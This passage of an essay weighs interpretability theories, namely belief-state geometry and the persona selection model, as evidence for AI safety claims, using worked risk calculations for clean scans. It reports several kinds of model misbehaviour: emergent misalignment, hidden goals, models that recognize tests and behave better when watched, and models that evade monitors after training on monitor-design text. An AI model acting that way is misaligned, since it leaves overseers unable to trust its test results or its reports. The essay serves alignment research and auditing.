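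With a suitable penalty, the regression found directions that steered the network's predictions roughly as the theory requires. The error after interventions fell about a hundredfold, but the error in recovering the beliefs rose about fortyfold, and the triangle was visibly distorted. The crisp fractal was therefore partly a product of directions the network doesn't use. Cross-validation would not have exposed this, because on sequences left out of the fit, ordinary regression still recovered beliefs about ten times more accurately than the penalized version.

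The distortion may arise because weighted sums of the last layer's activations determine the logarithms of the next-letter probabilities, and taking logarithms bends the triangle. If so, the shape could be less distorted in an earlier layer, which someone could check with the same interventions.

It is also uncertain whether training leads to exact beliefs. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues, and the fit kept improving. In one run a hundred times as long, the error eventually rose again and began to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was approaching a slightly different representation, since a transformer of finite size can't compute the beliefs exactly. This explains the rise after the fact, but it also led him to expect the levelling off before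 it appeared, though his simple model failed to match the curve in detail.

### From an unexpected fractal to a second attention head

An ideal observer applies each update to the result of the last, but an attention layer can only add up contributions from earlier positions. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) studied one-layer transformers in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* and found an unexpected fractal between the attention step and the neurons that follow it. They explained it as the closest the layer could get to the ideal observer's beliefs by addition alone. The layer starts from the belief held before any letters and adds the correction that each letter would justify on its own.

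For Mess3, the correction from a letter n places back shrinks in proportion to (1 − 3x)ⁿ, where x is the chance of moving to each of the other two states. If x is 0.15, the factors for one, two and three places back are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17. The network's attention weights decreased with distance at this rate. Piotrowski and colleagues had noticed this pattern before they adopted the explanation, so the explanation accounts for both the fractal and the decay after the fact.

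A better test comes from processes that rarely stay in the same state. If x is 0.45, the factor is −0.35, which means that seeing an A is evidence against state 1 one step later and for it two steps later. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single attention head (one independent set of attention weights) can't produce the alternating signs, but two heads with opposite effects can. Networks with one head predicted such processes worse, and networks with two heads developed the expected pattern. This counts as a novel prediction in Worrall's sense, because nobody needed the negative case to explain the original fractal.

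The explanation worked best when each state emitted its own letter with a probability between 20% and 60%, and the fit gradually worsened outside that range. The 2024 Mess3 process, at 85%, is outside the range. Piotrowski and colleagues left a full account of the deviations for later. Until someone can calculate the deviations, we can't tell much from a poor fit at 85% about whether the explanation is wrong or only approximate.

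### Larger processes and language models

Beliefs about larger processes soon need more dimensions than a network has. If a process consists of five independent parts with three states each, it has 3⁵ = 243 combined states, and a belief about them takes 242 numbers. An observer who tracks each part separately needs only 10. In 2024, Shai and colleagues suggested that a network with the lowest possible loss needs as many dimensions as the smallest generating process has states. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that the network instead keeps a separate belief about each part, which takes fewer dimensions.

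This revision could have made the theory looser, because many processes can be divided in more than one way. It remains testable if researchers calculate the number of dimensions before examining the network. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) follows that order for agents that influence one another. It specifies the process, computes the shape and its dimension exactly, and then tests whether the network represents them. Ray, Riechers and Shai, in *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, extend the approach to data from several different generators, where the observer must also infer which generator is active. They recover a set of cones that grow and shrink with the evidence, but because they used linear regression, the cones need the same intervention test as the Mess3 triangle.

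The most demanding prediction so far concerns language models not trained on these processes. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models prompts of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed. By the end of a prompt, the models usually predicted the next letter well. Linear regression on activations from the best layer for each model and process explained 83–99% of the variance in beliefs at positions left out of the fit.

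Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because the scores were also high for several processes when the prompts contained only short-range patterns. Comparing activations with next-letter probabilities is more informative. For each process, Balcells and colleagues calculated how much of the belief can't be recovered linearly from those probabilities. That amount is zero for Mess3 but can be large for other processes. It had a correlation of 0.85 or more with the advantage of activations over next-letter probabilities in recovering the belief. If models tracked only the next letter, there would be no reason to expect this correlation.

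Balcells and colleagues also intervened on the models' activations. They fitted a map in the opposite direction, from beliefs to activations, which avoids giving large weights to directions that hardly vary. When they used it to install a different belief at the last ten positions, the models' predictions moved towards those the new belief implied. Installing a random belief did not have this effect. These results count as successful predictions in a new setting, although the processes were chosen because the models could predict them. The experiments also leave open whether the part of a belief that doesn't affect the next letter influences later predictions. That part distinguishes their theory from its rival.

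### Ordinary text

All these tests require knowing the hidden process. Nobody knows the process behind ordinary text, so nobody can calculate which shape a language model should contain. Shai and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the full set of beliefs would have too many dimensions for the residual stream anyway. A model would have to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet determine how.

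In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for triangles and similar shapes without predicting a particular one in advance. Levinson grouped sparse autoencoder features that lie close together and kept 13 groups that seemed to form such a shape. In five of them, a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature in the group did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. But several ordinary features that each carry some information would also predict better together than the best one alone, so passing doesn't show that the model holds beliefs.

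Only one of the five groups also did well when Levinson used it to steer the model's text. Its corners seemed to stand for first, second and third person, but a second model that judged the text could not reliably recognize the second-person corner. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. The search also tested a much weaker claim than the Mess3 experiment, because any triangle with any meaning would have counted as a success.

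The theory also becomes hard to refute at this point. Shai and colleagues note that a hidden Markov model with infinitely many states can generate any collection of sequences. A defender who finds a circle or a cluster in a language model can therefore look for a process whose belief states have that shape. They suggest explaining the circle of weekdays this way, and they say their framework accounts for the board positions that others had already found in networks trained on Othello. Both explanations would only accommodate known findings unless the choice of process also implied something nobody had measured.

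Games with hidden information would allow a stricter test. In Othello both players see the whole board, so a belief about the state of the game is just a position. In a card game whose players choose legal moves at random, the rules determine the exact probability of each hand an opponent might hold. Researchers could calculate those probabilities, train a network on records of play that omit the hands, and intervene on the network to check whether it uses the probabilities.

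## How much weight alignment researchers should give these theories

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, can use a theory of neural network internals to suggest experiments, build tools, or support a claim that a model is safe. These uses need very different amounts of evidence.

Even a false theory can suggest good experiments. McCracken and colleagues started from the idea that networks add with the Chinese remainder theorem, found frequencies it couldn't explain, and arrived at a better theory. At this stage, the main harm from a bad theory is wasted research time. That can still be a lot of time if the theory is popular, since Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* estimates that the equivalent of 100–200 full-time researchers are trying to reverse-engineer networks.

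People can also test a tool without settling the theory behind it. Anthropic's *Assistant axis* describes a direction in activation space that shows how far a language model has drifted from its usual helpful character. One tool monitors this drift, and another, activation capping, limits it. If capping reduces harmful outputs, it is useful whatever the direction represents. The theory matters again when someone uses the tool in untested conditions.

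A claim that a model is safe depends much more on theory. Suppose a developer searches a model's activations for signs of a hidden goal, finds none, and releases the model. The developer is trusting that the theory behind the search covers every way the model could have stored such a goal.

### What a clean scan is worth

Suppose 10% of models have a hidden goal, and a scan detects 95% of those models if the theory behind it is complete. If the theory is incomplete, most hidden goals lie outside what the scan covers, so it detects only 10%. Either way, it wrongly flags 5% of the models without a hidden goal.

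Out of 1,000 models, 100 have a hidden goal and 900 don't. The scan clears 855 of the 900. If the theory is complete, the scan also clears 5 of the 100, so 5 of the 860 cleared models, or about 0.6%, have a hidden goal. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that the theory is complete should expect the scan to catch

(0.6 × 95%) + (0.4 × 10%) = 61%

of the hidden goals and miss 39 of the 100. The risk after a clean scan is then 39 in 894, or about 4.4%, more than seven times as high.

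| Chance that the theory is complete | Hidden goals caught | Risk after a clean scan | Risk after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 0.6% | 68% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 1.6% | 66% |
| 60% | 61% | 4.4% | 58% |
| 0% | 10% | 9.5% | 18% |

Moderate doubt about the theory hardly changes what researchers should conclude from an alarm. They can also follow up an alarm, for example by changing the suspicious activations and watching what the model does, whereas a clean scan gives them nothing to follow up.

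Improving the scan doesn't help much either. At 60% trust, a scan that never missed a goal covered by the theory would lower the risk only from 4.4% to 4.0%, while evidence that raised trust in the theory to 80% would lower it to 2.5%. A second clean scan based on the same theory would lower the risk only to 3.9%, even if the two scans' errors were otherwise independent, because both would probably miss a goal outside the theory. A clean result on a behavioural test that also caught 61% of hidden goals, with the same rate of false alarms but misses unrelated to the scan's, would lower it to 1.8%.

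These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but a theory's history gives some idea of how much to trust that it is complete. When Anthropic widened its definition of a feature in 2024 to include circles, researchers could describe representations that the old definition had left out. A 2023 scan that looked only for single directions could have missed a goal stored in a more complicated shape. A refinement can improve a theory and also show that earlier safety claims rested on an incomplete version. If a theory has needed several such extensions, it would be odd to assume that it won't need another.

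### Language models as casts of characters

Developers already use one disputed theory to make decisions about training. *The persona selection model*, an essay Anthropic published in 2026, describes a language model as something like an author who can write many characters, one of which is the assistant that people talk to. The essay credits earlier versions of the idea to 2022 work by Andreas and janus.

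Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. To continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he wants himself, the model has to keep track of what each of them wants and knows. The essay calls the characters a model can simulate personas. In post-training, developers adjust the model's answers in dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant. According to the theory, this mainly changes the model's estimate of what sort of character the Assistant is. Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, a shorter account, describes the Assistant before post-training as "pure roleplay" and holds that the basic picture stays the same afterwards.

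The essay treats each training example as evidence about the Assistant. Suppose a model gives 99% probability to a helpful persona and 1% to a malicious one. The helpful persona would slip a security hole into someone's code 1% of the time, and the malicious one 50% of the time. After training on one such example, the probability of the malicious persona is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 34%,

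and after a second example it is 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, and both personas would supply it 90% of the time, the probability would stay at 1%. Real training need not follow this rule exactly, and the essay considers the strict version, in which fine-tuning is nothing but such updating, somewhat too strong for the evidence.

### Explained afterwards, or predicted

In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code in response to simple requests. The model then expressed wishes to harm people or take over the world in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. According to the persona theory, it happens because people who sneak security holes into code are more likely than others to be malicious.

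That explanation came after the result, and it could have covered other results. A defender could have proposed the persona of an incompetent programmer if the model had become careless about everything, or a sarcastic persona if it had started mocking users. The essay lists sarcasm among the traits that such training should strengthen. Emergent misalignment alone is therefore weak evidence for the theory.

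In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, for example by saying that the United States has 38 states. Few kinds of character use those names, so a different change would have been harder for the theory to accommodate here.

Researchers could also predict the persona before fine-tuning, rather than choose one afterwards to fit the results. They could have the pre-trained model continue stories in which someone secretly adds security holes to a colleague's code, and count how often that person turns out to be malicious, incompetent or sarcastic. Those proportions would be a prediction of how fine-tuning on insecure code will change the Assistant.

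Inoculation prompting, which two groups described in 2025, comes closer to a prediction. Researchers keep the insecure code in the training data but change the user's message to ask for it. The model then does not become broadly misaligned. The persona theory implies this result without adjustment, since writing insecure code on request shows only that the Assistant follows instructions. The result also counts against the rival idea that insecure code damages a model regardless of context. The essay appeared after these experiments, so the result is novel in Worrall's sense but not in Popper's.

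However, a more mundane explanation also fits inoculation prompting. Training changes a model less when the model already gives the desired answer a high probability, and a request for insecure code makes insecure code likely. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could take a model that refuses to write insecure code even for a security class and train it to comply with such requests. Compliance would be unlikely at first, so training would have to change the model a lot. Under the mundane explanation, broad misalignment should then return. Under the persona theory, the Assistant should become more obedient but not malicious.

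Evidence from inside networks also supports the theory. Wang and colleagues found an SAE feature in GPT-4o that became more active after training had made the model misaligned. The feature was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and changing its strength increased or reduced the misbehaviour. This finding is better evidence than a plausible story about malicious programmers, because the model could have learned to misbehave through something unrelated to any character. The essay rightly warns that features inherited from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers may find them disproportionately often.

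Later work on training complicates the picture. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (May 2026) trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well and on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped. Training on cases that resembled the test improved the test score but not the results on separate audits. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* summarises the lesson as teaching models "why instead of what" in diverse contexts.

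The persona essay had recommended adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data, so their success counts in the theory's favour, though it was not a blind prediction because Anthropic had already trained on such stories. The failure of the test-like cases is harder for the theory to explain. If good behaviour in training makes the Assistant a better character, the improvement should have shown up in the audits too. A defender can reply that many characters would behave well in those cases, including one who behaves only when someone is watching, so the training gave little evidence about which character the Assistant is. Advice that gives reasons would distinguish such characters better. This reply is sensible, but varied training data usually helps models generalize, whether or not personas are involved. A fair comparison would keep the variety of the training data constant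 and change only what the answers reveal about character.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Yet training on a narrow bad habit can change a model's whole character. The persona theory can accommodate both results because it allows the Assistant's persona to vary with context. But a theory that fits broad and narrow effects equally well gets no support from either. The persona theory needs a rule for predicting, before training, how far a given set of examples will generalize.

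### What the persona theory rules out

According to the essay, the Assistant's traits are "a key determiner" of how an AI assistant behaves. The word "key" makes this hard to refute, since it leaves room for any number of other causes. The essay also discusses several kinds of behaviour that don't seem to fit and explains each of them:

- Some models that are good at mathematics have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The essay attributes such mistakes to the limits of the underlying model, as when an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water gives a character the wrong figure.
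- Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it was, answered "No", and then corrected itself. The proposed explanation is that the model was trying to combine contradictory beliefs about the Assistant.
- Certain strings of near-gibberish make models comply with harmful requests. The essay compares them to getting the story's author drunk.

Each explanation might be true, but together they could explain away almost any behaviour that no human character would show. The explanation from limited ability is testable because it implies that the model should also fail without the Assistant, for instance when continuing a plain list of arithmetic facts. It could not explain the second case, where the model had just got the sum right. The explanation from contradictory beliefs about the Assistant would need separate evidence, such as an intervention that weakens one of the beliefs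 and stops the contradiction.

The theory does rule out some things. It would be weakened if models' representations of the Assistant had nothing in common with their representations of other characters, and the essay grants that researchers might have found this. It would also be weakened if narrow training regularly produced broad changes that no character would combine, such as if training a model on insecure code made it fond of prime numbers.

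A much bolder version holds that personas account for everything that matters. On the essay's "operating system view", the underlying model has no goals, just as the laws of physics have none, and all goal-directed behaviour comes from the characters. The opposite view compares the model to a shoggoth, a fictional alien monster, that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. A view in between is easier to test. On that view, training for user engagement might produce a model that switches persona whenever the user seems bored. None of the personas would want to keep the user talking, but the system as a whole would act as if it wanted to. An auditor who examined each persona separately would miss this.

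The essay's safety argument needs the bolder version of the theory. It suggests that dangerous behaviour will come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, which auditors can learn to recognize from text about people. A scan for bad traits would then be very useful. But the essay leaves open whether personas explain everything, and says that much more post-training could make it easier for models to acquire goals of their own. Networks trained from scratch to play chess and Go pursue goals without having learned a persona. A clean scan for bad personas therefore deserves the sort of discount that raised the risk from 0.6% to 4.4%.

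The theory can still guide choices that take little effort and are easy to check. If a developer wants a model to keep its instructions confidential, the essay recommends training it to say that it can't disclose them instead of denying that it has any, since training on a lie may make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere. The honest answer does no harm if the theory is wrong, and researchers can test whether the dishonest answer makes a difference by training one copy of a model on each.

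### How much understanding does safety need?

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, by Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes the best-known case for trying to understand networks thoroughly. He argues that tests of behaviour are unreliable when the danger is deception, and compares them to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wants something like an MRI scan that would have a high probability of finding tendencies to lie or seek power, along with many other problems. He thinks partial progress is useful too, since every advance makes it easier to diagnose some problems.

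Amodei's argument shows why a complete theory would be valuable, but not that any current theory is close to complete. In 2025 he used superposition to explain why most neurons look incoherent, but Cammarata's essay has since reopened the question of whether they are. Amodei also estimated that even a small model may contain a billion concepts, while Anthropic had found only about 30 million in one medium-sized model. If most concepts are still missing, that is a good reason not to be reassured when a scan finds no problems.

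Google DeepMind's interpretability team has lowered its ambitions. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from reverse-engineering whole networks to working on problems that matter directly for safety, with progress measured on tasks that can show whether a method works. Its main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which could sometimes tell that it was being tested, making its good behaviour in tests hard to interpret. When Jack Lindsey's team changed the model's activations to suppress this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. Nanda (2025) points out in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering did better here than more complex methods.

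This example supports Amodei's worry about behavioural tests, but it didn't require a complete theory of the model. An incomplete theory is often good enough for finding a problem, as the researchers did here. If steering had revealed no misbehaviour, the result would have been much harder to interpret, because the researchers might have suppressed only part of the awareness. A method can also do well on a measurable task for the wrong reasons, as the false carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B did, so researchers who take the pragmatic approach still need to check what their tools measure.

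Anthropic's own team has since moved in a similar direction. According to Lindsey, the team used to aim mainly for full understanding and now favours work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, which makes it harder to catch misbehaviour by reading what a model writes. Researchers therefore need a reliable scan more than before, but two leading teams have put less effort into the theory that would make a clean result convincing. Their decisions suggest that people who know the field well don't expect such a theory soon, though the decisions aren't evidence that one is impossible.

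Some sceptics think people will never be able to reduce a large network to a short account of its smallest parts. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that this is because large networks are complex systems, and that researchers should study larger patterns instead. inneratom-ai's measurements lend this some support, since the largest Gemma 3 model needed 286,000 neurons for a single token. But a long list of parts may still have a short description. For example, modular addition networks have many neurons, but a few cosines account for most of what they do. The sceptics' claim would be easier to test if they predicted how fast the shortest adequate explanation should grow with model size.

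Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that people built neural networks and can measure everything in them, whereas biologists have made progress on systems that are much harder to study. He also says interpretability has already improved models. For example, researchers designed better alternatives to the transformer after discovering induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. These are good reasons to keep doing the research, but they don't show that it can support safety claims, and Potts wrote that he still had no success story to point to in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering to its users in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour. OpenAI fixed the problem by changing the model's training and instructions, with no public sign that anyone had used a theory of its internals.

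That has begun to change. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* mentions a method that turns activations into readable descriptions. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, it revealed that the model had recognized a test without saying so. Like the steering of Sonnet 4.5, this found something that was present, but it doesn't show that the method would find everything that matters. Potts's plan for someone whose livelihood depended on assessing a model seems right for now. He would rely mainly on large teams trying to make the model misbehave, and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

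### Falsifiable hypotheses and explanatory virtues

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, blame many of the field's mistakes on untested intuition. Their main example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a network's decision. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues found that many methods produced nearly identical maps after the network's weights were randomized, and that some maps resembled the output of a program that only finds edges. A map that highlights a cat's ears can therefore look convincing even though it may depend little on what the network learned. In another experiment, maps did not help people predict what a network would answer.

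Leavitt and Morcos recommend clear hypotheses that state what result would count against them, and measurements instead of striking pictures. This would have exposed the problems with saliency maps sooner. But it is easy to write a falsifiable hypothesis that hardly matters, such as that a particular image activates a given neuron more than any other image does. A theory's defender can also blame a failed test on an auxiliary assumption, as Duhem pointed out, so it helps to state beforehand which assumptions the test relies on and how to check them separately.

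Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose comparing explanations by a list of virtues drawn from the philosophy of science. They distinguish accuracy from fruitfulness, roughly as philosophers distinguish accommodation from successful prediction. They also want explanations to be hard to vary, meaning that no small change improves the score

hv(E) = log P(data | E) − k(E),

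where k(E) measures the complexity of explanation E. Suppose an explanation has a log probability of −50 and a complexity of 10, for a score of −60. Someone adds an exception that raises the fit to −48 and the complexity to 13. The score falls to −61, so the exception isn't worth having. If it had raised the fit to −45, the score would have been −58, and the original explanation would not have been hard to vary.

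The formula expresses the complaint against endless exceptions well, but it has the same problem as Akaike's formula, because someone has to measure complexity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi discuss three kinds of simplicity, which can rank explanations differently. "The Assistant has become malicious" is a short sentence, but it relies on everything a reader knows about malicious people. A score based on old data also can't establish that an explanation will hold for the next model. Fruitfulness therefore deserves more weight than the other virtues when judging a safety claim.

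### Preregistration and public forecasts

Preregistration would stop researchers from choosing a similarity measure, a persona or a size of neighbourhood after seeing the results. It works less well for neural networks than for drug trials, because anyone can download a model, run the experiment in an afternoon and only then register a prediction. Predictions about models that don't exist yet avoid this problem. Preregistration also suits only the later stages of research, since nobody could have registered a search for the circular representation of weekdays before suspecting it existed.

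A detailed public plan for auditing a language model could end up in the training data of the model it was meant to test. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June* reports that training on text about monitors or evaluation design led models to evade monitors and to score as safer on benchmarks. Auditors could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan, which commits them to its exact wording without revealing it, and release the plan after the audit.

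Public forecasts can make a whole research programme accountable. Amodei has offered two. Anthropic's goal is that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and he would bet strongly on a dependable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years of his 2025 essay. He deserves credit for giving dates, but he didn't say how reliable detection must be or which problems count, so supporters and critics may disagree in 2027 about whether Anthropic has succeeded. It would be easier to judge a forecast that an independent team will find at least 80% of the hidden goals another company has planted in models, with no more than 5% false alarms.

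Forecasts about the field also provide little evidence about any particular theory. A scan could meet a forecast target because of better engineering even if superposition is wrong. To test a theory, its defenders would have to predict something that rival theories don't, such as how many separate computations a sound method will find in a layer of an unreleased model.

### Planted goals

Blind auditing exercises come closest to testing what a safety claim needs. In one that Amodei describes at Anthropic, one team secretly gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several teams succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. This doesn't show that they needed the tools, which would require a comparison with equally skilled teams who didn't have them. The teams also knew there was a flaw to find. A fairer exercise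 would include models with no planted flaw, so that the organizers could count false alarms.

Success so far is partial. MATS, a programme that trains alignment researchers, describes a method called Diff Mining that found more than a third of the biases planted in models, with no prior information about them. If a scan caught a third of hidden goals, with 5% false alarms, a clean result would reduce the risk in the earlier example only from 10% to about 7%.

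It also takes many trials to establish a high detection rate. A method that finds ten out of ten planted goals might still have a true detection rate as low as 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level. It would have to find 59 out of 59 to show, with the same confidence, that its true rate is at least 95%. Each trial needs a separately trained model, and the goals have to differ enough that a method can't succeed by learning one team's habits.

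The hardest objection is that planted goals may differ from goals that arise by themselves. Researchers usually plant a goal through a short burst of extra training, which may leave traces that are unusually easy to find. Suppose a scan catches 95% of planted goals, but there is a 70% chance that models store natural goals in the same way. If they don't, the scan catches 10% of natural goals, as before. The risk after a clean scan is then about 3.4%, and testing on more planted goals of the same kind would not lower it. Researchers could reduce this uncertainty by planting goals in many different ways, including early in training, and by scanning older models in which people later discovered misbehaviour that nobody had planted.
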